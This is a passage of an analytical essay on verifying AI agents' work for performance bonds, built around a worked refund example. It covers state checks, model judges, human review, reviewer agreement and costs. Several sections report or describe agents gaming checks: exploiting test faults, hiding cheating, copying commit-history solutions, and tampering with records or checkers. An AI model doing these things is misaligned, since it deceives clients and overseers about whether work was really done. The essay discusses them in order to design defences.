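| The agent never requested a refund | The processor's log has no request from the agent's login |
| The payment processor was down | The log shows failed attempts, or the processor confirms the outage |
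| The shop's account had too little money | The processor rejected the request and gave this reason |
| The customer's card had expired | The refund went out and came back |

Only the first is clearly the agent's fault. In the other cases, what the agent did next may matter. An agent that met an outage at noon and gave up might deserve less leniency than one that tried again that evening and told the shop. The contract can set conditions that a program can check. For example, it could excuse the operator if the log shows three attempts over 24 hours and then a message to the shop.

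Without such rules, a failure is much harder to explain than to notice. *Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) describes an automated test in which a slow network keeps a loading screen open for a few extra seconds. The agent waits and completes the task, but the test fails because the agent's steps no longer match the recorded timing.

Their remedy is to use 2 to 10 successful runs to learn what success requires. The method finds the screens that every successful run had to pass through, and fails a new run only if one of these is missing or out of order. It ignores loading screens because some successful runs never show them. In a test with an agent that operated a code editor, the method classified every run correctly, while the agent's own reports were right 82.2% of the time.

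The same test also measured how well the method recognised failures caused by the agent rather than by a bug in the software. The method scored only 52.2% on F1, which combines how many of the agent's errors a method finds with how often it is right when it blames the agent. The agent's own reports scored zero. A method that found half the agent's errors and was right half the time when it blamed the agent would score 50%, and half the forfeitures based on it would punish operators for bugs in someone else's software.

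The developers ran this test themselves, on one suite, and the method compared screenshots instead of querying records. A payment processor's log might do considerably better, since it records rejected requests and the reasons for them. But it has no record of a request that never reached the processor. Evidence of such a request would be in the records of the agent or of the network between the agent and the processor, and the operator may be the only one who kept any.

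### State checks against a language model judge

Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of verifier. They had AI agents write checks for 33 desktop programs, including spreadsheets, browsers and music notation software. The checks read saved files, databases and the programs' own interfaces. Wei and colleagues used them in 1,000 tasks with about seven criteria each.

Human annotators judged 120 completed runs. Wei and colleagues then applied the state checks and a model judge to the same runs, using the same criteria. The model judge read the agent's actions and a selection of screenshots. The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model judge matched it on 95.

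Many of the judge's difficulties came from mistakes that barely show on a screen. One agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both into one. The result looks about right in a screenshot, but a program that opens the file finds one of the cells empty. In command-line tasks, the decisive error message could have scrolled out of view.

The published results don't separate wrongful failures from missed ones, so they give a range for the bond but not exact values of α and β. Suppose 80 of the 120 runs were successes. If all seven of the state checks' errors were wrongful failures, α would be about 9%, and a bond between about $49 and $171 would work for the refund job. If all seven were missed failures, β would be 17.5% and any bond above about $55 would work. The judge made 25 errors, so its result depends much more on which kind they were. If all 25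 were wrongful failures, α would be 31% and no bond would work.

On individual criteria, the state checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time, and the judge did so 92.2% of the time. Both verifiers did better on whole tasks than they would have if these errors had been independent, probably because errors cluster, as they did in the photo program. An error also doesn't change the verdict on a run that fails for another reason.

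### What it took to get there

The checks were worse at first, although each had already passed tests on the real software. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple calibration tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with those of a language model that inspected each run. The two disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 tasks, and the check was wrong in 76 of these, or 17% of all 450.

An automated procedure then rewrote the faulty checks, with up to three attempts each. It repaired 47 on the first attempt, 15 on the second and six on the third, and left eight unrepaired. The checks then agreed with people on 94.1% of the 120 runs, up from 85.2%. The 85.2% can't be exact, since 102 matches out of 120 would be 85.0% and 103 would be 85.8%, but the improvement is about ten or eleven runs.

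The repairs relied on a language model to notice the errors, so a mistake that both the model and the check made would have gone unnoticed. The model was the less accurate verifier overall, but it was useful because it made different mistakes. A shop and an operator could do the same before any money is at stake by running the check and a judge on old refunds and having someone examine each disagreement.

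The parties should also save everything the check reads. The repair procedure kept each run's final state fixed, so a corrected check could run on the same data. If an operator loses its bond because of a bug in the check, the parties can fix the check and rerun it on the saved response from the payment system.

The comparison also leaves out the work that state checks handle worst. Wei and colleagues selected tasks whose results a program could inspect, then excluded 17 because code couldn't fully verify at least one criterion, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. The 113 matches out of 120 therefore come from jobs that suit a state check. The refund job would not have qualified, because code can't fully verify the letter.

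### When the check records a failure

An agent loses bond money only after a verdict of failure, so the reliability of those verdicts should be examined separately. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures.

Two language models from different companies labelled every run from its screenshots, actions and stated reasoning. They attributed each failure to the agent, to a checker that had rejected good work, or to an impossible task, or marked it as unclear from the evidence. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. Each of these runs took the label the two human groups agreed on, or the majority vote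 where the groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures examined | Checker wrong | Task impossible | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
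| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The checker was at fault in 10.7% of the recorded failures, and another 4.7% came from impossible tasks. One OSWorld task required the agent to find the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. In AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked or blocked automated visitors. An operator would have failed to deliver in these cases, but taking its bond would be hard to justify.

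WorkArena is the closest of the five to the refund job because its checkers read specific fields in business records. The audit found no wrong verdicts there, but it sampled only 24. If 12% of such verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The OSWorld checkers also read a system's state, but they rejected eight valid solutions because the agents had reached the goal in a way the programmer hadn't anticipated. A refund checker might similarly reject store credit that the customer had asked for instead of money.

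The 10.7% differs from α because it is a share of recorded failures rather than of good jobs. Suppose a check records 40 failures and 60 successes in 100 jobs, and all the successes are real. If 10.7% of the failures are mistakes, the check has failed about four of 64 good jobs, so α is about 7%. If agents complied more often and α stayed the same, a larger share of the recorded failures would be wrongful.

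The labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and had the models judge again, one model found eight wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. An operator that wants to contest a state check's verdict therefore needs to keep a full record of the job. The audit covered only runs recorded as failures, so it can't be used to estimate how much bad work the same checkers passed.

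### Tests that reject correct code

An automated test suite works much like a state check, except that it runs the delivered code instead of querying an outside system. Programmers have used such tests as acceptance checks for decades, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reasons for caution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects, each with a description and hidden tests. OpenAI chose them from 1,699 problems, each of which had been reviewed by three experienced engineers.

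OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests checked repairs for three.
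- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

These 138 problems were the hardest for the model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the rest had no flaws, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would be flawed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. About 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

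The second audit also found tests that were too lenient. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose weak coverage as the problem, which means an incomplete repair could pass. The figure in the other review was 4.1%. The same method of writing tests therefore raised both α and β. Most of these tests came from the original projects, where a programmer had written them to confirm one particular repair, not to accept every valid one.

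Flawed hidden tests also favour anyone who has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included information from the project's release notes, where the parameter appears. In a bonded market, an operator with that knowledge would keep its bond, while a more careful newcomer would lose its own.

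Under Sharma's proposed rule, a task's acceptance test takes precedence over its description. The newcomer would then have no defence, even if its code were correct. That rule is only fair if the operator can read the test before posting the bond, or if the parties have tried the test on several different correct solutions. For the refund job, these could include two $20 refunds, a refund that took four days, and one on an order the customer had already partly returned. The parties should also try the test on incorrect solutions.

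### Reaching the checked state without doing the task

An agent can satisfy every rule in a check and still not do what the client wanted. The refund agent could return $40 to the customer's card and then charge the same card $40 on a new order. The check would pass because it reads only the original order. That order's record is accurate, but the check has no rule against the new charge.

The same thing happens in programming tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of earlier changes to their code. A copied repair might satisfy a client who only wants working code, but it would not satisfy one who is paying for new code or wants evidence that the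 agent can solve the next problem too.

So whether this is cheating depends on the obligation, and the answer can change the result enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on many of them, and METR calculated the result in three ways:

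| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as successes instead of failures multiplied the estimate by more than 20. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. A bond contract that voided jobs involving cheating and returned the deposit would have a worse problem, since an agent that couldn't do the work could cheat to get its operator's money back.

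A contract should therefore list the methods it forbids as well as the state it requires. A state check can enforce a few of these limits, for example by reading a log of the files the agent opened. For many others, a model judge or a person has to read the trajectory, which reintroduces the difficulties of model judges or the cost of human review.

### Altering the record or the checker

The other way to pass is to make the check read something false. If the refund agent can edit the shop's order database, it can mark the order as refunded without paying anyone. If it can edit the saved copy of the order, it can hide a shipping refund by making the refund appear to have been issued before the job began. It could also change the checking program or the address the program queries.

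This kind of gaming can work even when the rules are perfect, so adding more rules for the same database doesn't help. The remedy is to keep the agent away from the data and the program. The check should run on a machine that neither the agent nor its operator can access, and the saved copy should be stored somewhere the agent can't write to.

Capable agents do attack checkers without anyone telling them to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that, in METR's tests, the model exploited faults in the test software, found answers it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand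 how an automated scorer worked.

An operator may therefore lose its bond over tampering that it neither ordered nor knew about. The operator should probably still bear this loss, because it chose the agent and can restrict the agent's access. The client should assume that the agent will look for weaknesses in the check even if the operator is honest.

### Who controls the data

A verdict is only as trustworthy as the party that can change the record behind it. For the refund, the check could read several records:

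| Record | Who can change it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | The operator | That the agent claims to have sent the refund |
| The shop's order database | The shop, and the agent if it has write access | That the shop's system lists a refund |
| The payment processor's record | The processor | That the processor sent the money |
| The customer's bank statement | The bank | That the money arrived |

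The agent's log can't be the evidence of success, because the operator gains from that verdict. If the shop receives the forfeited bond, it gains from a verdict of failure, and could delete the database entry for a $40 refund to collect the $100 bond. The payment processor has no stake in the dispute, and its record is close to the event. The bank's record would be better evidence that the customer has the money, but the operator and the shop usually can't get it without the customer's help.

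The shop can still influence the processor's record because it owns the account there. It could refund the shipping charge itself after the agent finishes and then blame the agent. A log of who made each change would expose this, unless the shop also created the agent's login and kept a copy of the password. The operator can prevent that by having its agent sign each request with a secret key that the shop never holds.

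The verifier should also query the processor directly, using its own read-only access. If the operator instead sends a text file that it says came from the processor, the operator could have changed it. A smart contract can't query the processor itself, because programs on a blockchain can't open web pages or call outside services. Someone has to deliver the data, and the contract needs a way to tell whether that person altered it.

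### Signed receipts and attested web data

A digital signature can solve the delivery problem. The processor would write a receipt for the refund and use a secret key to compute a signature from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact receipt. The operator, the shop or a stranger could deliver it, since changing $4 to $40 would make the signature invalid.

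A receipt also preserves what the record contained at a particular time, so the parties can still check it after the order has changed. It should include the order, amount, card, status and time. It should also name the job it is evidence for, because otherwise an operator could submit the same receipt for two jobs. Participants in the *ERC-8210* discussion wanted to remove this risk by tying each verification record to one claim.

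The signature shows that the receipt came from the processor, but the processor can still be wrong. A receipt for an accepted request isn't evidence that the money arrived, and a receipt for yesterday's refund doesn't rule out a reversal this morning. An operator can also choose which receipts to submit, and would readily submit the one for the $40 refund while withholding the one for the shipping refund. To rule out other refunds, the verifier needs a signed list of everything that happened to the order, or direct access to the order's records.

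Some online services sign their messages with a secret they share with the business that receives them. The business can then detect messages forged by outsiders, but it could use the same secret to forge one itself, so the signature doesn't prove to the operator that the service sent the message. A bond contract needs a signature that only the service can produce, and many services don't offer one.

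Attested web data is a way around this that doesn't require the service to cooperate. Someone who opens a web page over an ordinary encrypted connection can be confident that it came from the real site, but they can't prove this to anyone else, because their own computer holds the keys to the connection and they could have used them to fake the page. In one kind of attestation, a third party, often called a notary, helps set up the connection and holds a share of the key. The user then can't invent a response alone, and the notary can sign a statement about what the site sent. Other systems run the connection on hardware designed to stop its owner from interfering.

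With this method, the operator could log in to the processor, open the page for the order, and prove its contents to a smart contract while hiding the customer's other details. The parties would have to trust that the notary wasn't working with the operator, or that nobody had compromised the hardware. The proof also doesn't show that the site's data is accurate, so attesting a page on the shop's own website proves only what the shop chose to display. As with receipts, the operator decides which page to open and when.

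### Unwanted side effects

Most checks confirm that the required change took place, but a client usually also wants the agent to leave everything else alone. The refund agent might also close the customer's account, delete the complaint, or refund a second order. The last rule in the check covers only changes to this one order. To find changes elsewhere, the program would have to compare much more of the shop's records before and after the job, as SWE-MISBEHAVIOR does with files.

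A wider comparison finds more changes that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose the check has an α of 1% when other people's changes are excluded, and that in 4% of jobs somebody else changes one of the compared records while the agent is working. If the check attributed every change to the agent, its α would rise to about 5%, and the largest bond that an honest operator accepts would fall from $1,500 to about $300. Counting only changes made under the agent's login avoids most of these errors, but it misses damage that the agent causes indirectly, such as a refund triggering an automatic rule that cancels the customer's subscription.

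Making the side effects impossible may be cheaper. The shop could give the agent a login that can only refund up to $40, on this order, to the original card. The agent then couldn't steal the refund, which removes the $40 gain from cheating. With an α of 5% and a β of 20%, the smallest bond that deters cheating falls from $60 to about $7, and the bond needed to keep out operators that can't do the work falls from $75 to $25. A developer who couldn't afford the original $100 deposit might be able to afford $25.

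## Human review: how reviewers decide and how far they agree

A state check can't detect whether the refund agent's letter misleads the customer, and the agent's writing can bias a language model judge's verdict. A person can read the letter, compare it with the returns policy, and phone the shop if something is missing. But experts who judge the same work often disagree, and their time can cost more than the bond.

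### Client, expert or panel

The client is the cheapest reviewer and knows best what the job was for. But if it also receives the forfeited bond, it gains $100 by finding fault with the letter, so its approval is more believable than its rejection. A contract can account for this by returning the bond as soon as the client approves the work and sending every rejection to someone else.

A neutral expert gains nothing from either verdict if the fee is the same both ways. But the expert has to learn the background from the file and may miss whatever the parties leave out. A panel can outvote one member's mistake, but it costs several times as much. Some blockchain systems instead have token holders vote on disputes, though these voters may have no expertise and no duty to read the file.

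### One review of the $40 refund

Suppose the agent wrote to the customer, "We have refunded your purchase," after refunding $40 for the item but not the $8 shipping charge. The shop claims this was misleading, and a neutral expert takes the case. The file should contain the obligation, the customer's complaint, the payment processor's record, the letter as the customer received it, and the copy of the returns policy that the parties saved before work started. The agent's log may help the expert find things, but it is evidence only of what the agent claimed.

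The file should leave out the size of the bond, the names of the parties, and any other verifier's verdict. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI systems in companies, also hides from graders whether a person or a model did the work, which can be hard to do. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared models' work with professionals' without labels, but they may sometimes have guessed the source from the style, and the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

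The expert first uses the processor's record to settle the amount and the shipping charge, which takes about a minute. The letter takes longer because the verdict depends on which standard the reviewer applies. Read literally, "your purchase" could include shipping, which would make the letter false. A reasonable customer might still have understood the letter correctly if the attached receipt listed the $40. A reviewer who asked whether a good professional would have sent the letter could fail it for being curt, although the obligation doesn't mention tone.

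In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on a freelance project. They had first tried detailed criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Asking about a reasonable client directs reviewers away from their own taste, but they may still disagree if they imagine different clients.

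The standard a reviewer applies can matter more than who the reviewer is. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological images, an expert scored how professionally the agents carried out and reported their work. Five runs scored below 0.1 for their results but between 0.74 and 0.82 for their conduct. If a bond had depended on professional conduct, the operators of those agents would probably have kept it.

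Finally, the expert records the verdict and the reasons for it. The form in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a useful model. Code reviewers used it to record their decision, the main reason for any rejection, how close the work was to acceptable, their confidence from 1 to 10, and the time they took. For the refund, the expert might write that the payment was correct, but that the letter implied a full refund and didn't mention that the policy excludes shipping. If the expert had overlooked the receipt attached to the letter, the operator could then point to it.

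Reviews can be quick. Mazeika and colleagues allowed their reviewers 20 minutes per project, and the average review took 11.4 minutes, though half the projects had taken a professional at least 11.5 hours. The reviewers had the professional's finished version to compare with, which must have helped. Reviewing a refund in ten minutes seems plausible if the file is complete.

The expert may be unable to decide if the file is incomplete. The expert in *BIABench* left 188 of 1,273 items (15%) undecided. A bond contract could let the expert ask for the missing evidence from whichever party should have it, and rule against that party if it refuses.

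### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out how reliable its reviewers are, the shop could have two of them judge the same 100 old letters separately. Suppose this is the result:

| | Reviewer B: accurate | Reviewer B: misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: accurate | 90 | 4 |
| Reviewer A: misleading | 4 | 2 |

The reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 letters, a raw agreement of 92%. But reviewer A called six letters misleading, and reviewer B agreed about only two of them. If these verdicts decided who kept the bond, most forfeitures would depend on which reviewer got the case.

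Cohen's κ, the measure of agreement beyond chance, reveals the problem. Its formula is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance. Each reviewer passes 94% of letters. If they did so at random, they would both pass a letter 88.4% of the time (0.94²) and both fail it 0.4% of the time (0.06²), so pₑ is 88.7%. Then

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29.

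If the reviewers had agreed to pass 46 letters and fail 46, with the same eight disagreements, raw agreement would still be 92% but κ would be 0.84.

The same thing happens with real data. On 221 critical items in *BIABench*, the expert and a language model judge agreed 97% of the time, but κ was only 0.52. The expert marked only eight items as failed, and the judge caught four of them.

*EnterpriseVal* recommends that a measure count towards a decision about an AI system only if the graders' κ is at least 0.6. Below that, it recommends revising the criteria rather than the system. The parties to a bond could apply the same rule before any money is at stake. If two reviewers can't agree on which old letters give an "accurate explanation", the obligation needs rewriting. The test should include plenty of bad letters, because κ is very uncertain when it depends on a handful of failures.

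### How far experts agree on agents' work

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, reports some of the best agreement between reviewers. The team divided each of 305 tasks into subgoals. For each step of an agent's run, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A more experienced reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers.

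| Question about each step | κ between annotator and reviewer |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 0.987 |
| Did this step complete it? | 0.940 |
| Did this step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 0.847 |

These annotators had unusual advantages. They had passed tests and received written definitions with worked examples. Wang and colleagues also excluded every task whose goal scored below five out of five for clarity. An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Few bond disputes will get that much attention, and disputes are more likely to arise over unclear obligations.

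Reviewers agreed least on whether the subgoal was possible, which is close to the question of fault in a bond dispute, such as whether the refund failed because the agent gave up or because the payment processor was down. People still did much better on this question than the best language model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. People scored 91.6 and the model scored 61.9 on F1, a combined measure of errors found and errors wrongly alleged, averaged over the "possible" and "impossible" labels. In the final human labels, 15.3% of steps were aimed at something impossible, but the model marked only 5.1% that way. An operator would therefore have reason to want a human reviewer when the dispute is about who was to blame.

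Reviewers agree less when the work is more open-ended. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to compare pieces of work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people choosing at random between either piece and a tie would score about 56%. The team's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other.

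The panels of three in Mazeika and colleagues' study agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, but the best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the figure doesn't establish that reviewers could agree on which work was good. The team expects agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

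In the worst case, experts barely agree. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had two experts rate the quality of agents' analyses of lung cancer data. Their intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give matching scores and near 0 when one rater's scores don't help predict the other's, was −0.15. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of agent being compared. Agreement was hard to measure because the sample was small and most of the analyses were of similar quality. That similarity would also make a pass mark hard to apply fairly.

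### What software maintainers rejected

METR compared human review with automated tests. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote to fix problems in SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

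The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example too long or against the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes often failed to fix the problem despite passing the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests, but the maintainers rejected most of the additional passing changes for quality alone. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

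If the obligation is to fix a bug, the operator shouldn't lose its bond because the code that fixes it is ugly. A contract could require reviewers to give a main reason for rejecting a fix, as METR did, and the operator would forfeit the bond only if the reason was that the fix doesn't work or breaks something else.

To test how consistent the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which changes these were, and they accepted only about 68% of them. If we assume that all 47 were good, human review had an α of about 32%. For the refund job, an honest operator would then accept a bond of at most $47, but deterring cheating would take a bond of at least $66, even if the reviewers never missed a failure. Because the sample had only 47 changes, the true α could plausibly be anywhere from 20%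 to 46%.

Some of those rejections have causes other than inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and a project's standards may have changed since it accepted the original code. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the result doesn't show how often two maintainers would disagree today.

The maintainers judged about 85% of the 47 human changes, including many they had rejected, to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable. If that were the pass mark, α would be about 15% and an honest operator would accept a bond of up to $100. More of the models' changes would also pass, which would narrow the gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' from about 35 percentage points to 24.

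A maintainer who rejects a change normally asks the author to revise it, but the models in this study had no chance to revise their work. A bond contract could give the operator one round of corrections before any forfeiture. After a misleading letter, a second one that mentions the shipping charge might cost almost nothing and leave the customer just as well off.

### When human labels have errors

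The error rates of language model judges and state checks mostly come from comparing their verdicts with human labels, including those on OpenComputer's 120 runs. Mistakes in the labels make these error rates wrong too, and can distort them greatly when failures are rare.

Suppose agents complete 2,000 refunds, of which 1,900 are good and 100 are bad. Human reviewers misjudge 5% of each group, so they wrongly fail 95 good refunds, correctly fail 95 bad ones, and pass the other five. Now suppose a language model judge gets all 2,000 right. It passes 95 of the 190 refunds the reviewers failed, so its measured β is 50%, although its true β is zero. A shop that relied on this measurement would calculate that it needs a bond of about $90 to deter cheating, when $45 would be enough.

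The opposite can happen when a judge has learned to imitate the reviewers. Because it makes the same mistakes they do, its measured α and β look better than the true values.

The rate at which two reviewers disagree gives a rough lower limit on their error rate. If every case has a right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For the experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study, this lower limit is about 15%. Agreement gives no upper limit, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. For example, the three engineers who reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified let many flawed tests through.

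Telling which disagreements are errors and which are honest differences of opinion requires re-examining the cases. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, about 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's version ahead. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings called the work bad or catastrophic, so losing a comparison is poor evidence that an agent failed its obligation.

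### Fatigue and deference to machines

When most refunds are good, a reviewer can approve them all without reading the files and seldom be wrong. Long hours, piece rates and a run of good refunds make this tempting. The usual agreement figures won't reveal it, so the shop should occasionally include a refund it knows is bad and see whether the reviewer notices.

METR looked for a related effect, whether its maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw several models' attempts at the same problem in successive waves. The probability of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, which could easily be due to chance. The result is also consistent with a change of several points per wave in either direction. Because the test concerned repeated exposure to one problem, it doesn't measure tiredness at the end of a long day.

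The evidence on machine verdicts is more worrying but harder to interpret. Rosset and colleagues' outside reviewers changed some of their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and we can't tell from the labels alone when they were correcting a mistake and when they were deferring to the verifier.

The same doubt applies to *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026). Two of its authors checked a model's 160 scores for data analysis notebooks and agreed with 90.6% of them. They may have agreed because the scores were good, or they may have let doubtful ones stand.

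Deference to the judge could undo much of the benefit of human review. Suppose a judge has an α of 32%, and a reviewer who reads the file carefully corrects 85% of its wrongful failures. If the reviewer reads every file, α falls to about 5%, and the largest bond an honest operator accepts is about $313. If the reviewer reads only half the files and confirms the judge's verdict on the rest, α is about 18% and the largest bond is about $82.

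One simple precaution is for reviewers to decide before they see the machine's verdict. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the lecturer marked the comparison exams first, with students' names covered, and recorded the marks in a separate spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues adopted a similar rule for reviewers of human work. Reviewers who started from an annotator's labels were good at pointing out particular faults but struggled to give complete feedback, so the team had them label the whole run themselves first. This takes longer than checking someone else's answer, so a shop that added a machine judge to save reviewers' time would lose much of the saving.

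### What a review costs

Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. This was about a quarter of what it cost to do the work. The market price of a review is probably higher, because the experts were more experienced than the median worker and a dispute service would add its own charges.

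A bond below $86 is therefore worth less than one such review. At the same hourly rate, an 11.4-minute review would cost about $9. The shop must also allow for the chance of losing a genuine complaint. If it pays for the review and receives the bond when it wins, a complaint is worth making only if

(1 − β)B > K,

where K is the cost of the review.

The table below applies this to the refund job, assuming that every job goes to review and that each reviewer is wrong 15% of the time in both directions. A panel starts with two reviewers and adds a third only if they disagree, as *EnterpriseVal* proposes. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the panel is wrong about 6% of the time and needs 2.26 reviewers on average.

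| Review | Cost | Smallest bond that deters cheating | Smallest bond worth disputing | Largest bond an honest operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 11.4 minutes | $9 | $64 | $11 | $100 |
| Panel, 11.4 minutes each | $20 | $51 | $22 | $247 |
| One reviewer, 109 minutes | $86 | $64 | $101 | $100 |
| Panel, 109 minutes each | $194 | $51 | $206 | $247 |

With one long review, no bond works, because the shop needs at least $101 for a complaint to be worth the expense and an honest operator accepts no more than $100. The panel costs more but makes fewer mistakes, so a bond between $206 and $247 works. That advantage would shrink if the reviewers misunderstood the policy in the same way. A quick review is the better choice for a refund letter, provided reviewers don't make many more errors when they hurry.

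Making the loser pay for the review only shifts the cost. An honest operator would then have a 15% chance of losing both the bond and the $86, and would accept a bond of at most $14.

Reviewing fewer jobs helps more. If one job in five, chosen at random, gets a single long review, the bond can be between $320 and $500, well above the $101 that makes a dispute worthwhile. The average cost of review falls to about $17 a job, but that is still most of the $20 fee, and the operator needs several hundred dollars to deposit.

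### Is a human verdict more legitimate?

Many people would prefer a human reviewer to decide whether someone loses $100, even if a language model judged refund letters just as accurately. None of the studies above asked losing parties whether they accepted the verdict, so the case for this preference rests mainly on argument.

Accountability depends on who answers for mistakes, and the parties can arrange that for either human reviewers or models. One argument for human review is that a named reviewer who keeps misreading return policies can lose the work. A model can't suffer any such consequence, but the company that runs it can lose the contract or compensate the operator. An anonymous reviewer who never hears about successful appeals is hardly more accountable than the model.

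A human reviewer can also give reasons. Models write explanations too, sometimes very good ones, but these may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. People also sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards. Written reasons are useful to the operator because it can find a mistake in them and get the verdict reversed. They are much less useful when there is no appeal, as under ERC-8183.

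The right to be heard favours human review more clearly. Suppose a shop employee phoned the operator during the job to say that the letter shouldn't mention shipping, and no record of the call exists. A state check can't take the call into account, and a language model judge that accepted the operator's word would be easy to fool. A human reviewer can ring the employee and ask. This is partly an advantage in accuracy, so it doesn't show that a human verdict is better when accuracy is equal. But an individual developer who has lost a large part of their savings may also care about having had the chance to explain, while a company that runs thousands of refund agents probably cares much less.

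The main reply is that a consistent rule can be fairer. If reviewers disagree as often as Patwardhan and colleagues' experts did, two operators who send the same letter can easily get opposite verdicts depending on who reads it. A fixed judge treats the same file the same way, and operators can test it before they post a bond and set their prices to cover its mistakes.

Consistency also concentrates errors on the same people. A judge that penalizes an emotional tone will repeatedly fail the same honest operator, while inconsistent reviewers spread their mistakes across everyone. An operator can absorb an occasional wrongful forfeiture as a business cost, but one that loses every time has to leave the market. The argument for a consistent rule is therefore convincing only if operators can challenge the rule itself.

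Human review seems most valuable when the rule is unsettled. For example, a reviewer might hear both sides and decide that "We have refunded your purchase" misleads a customer who paid for shipping. The shop can then add an obligation to state in every letter whether the refund includes shipping. Later operators will know the rule before they post a bond, and a verifier that costs much less than a human reviewer can apply it.

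## Bribes, pressure and captured votes in human adjudication

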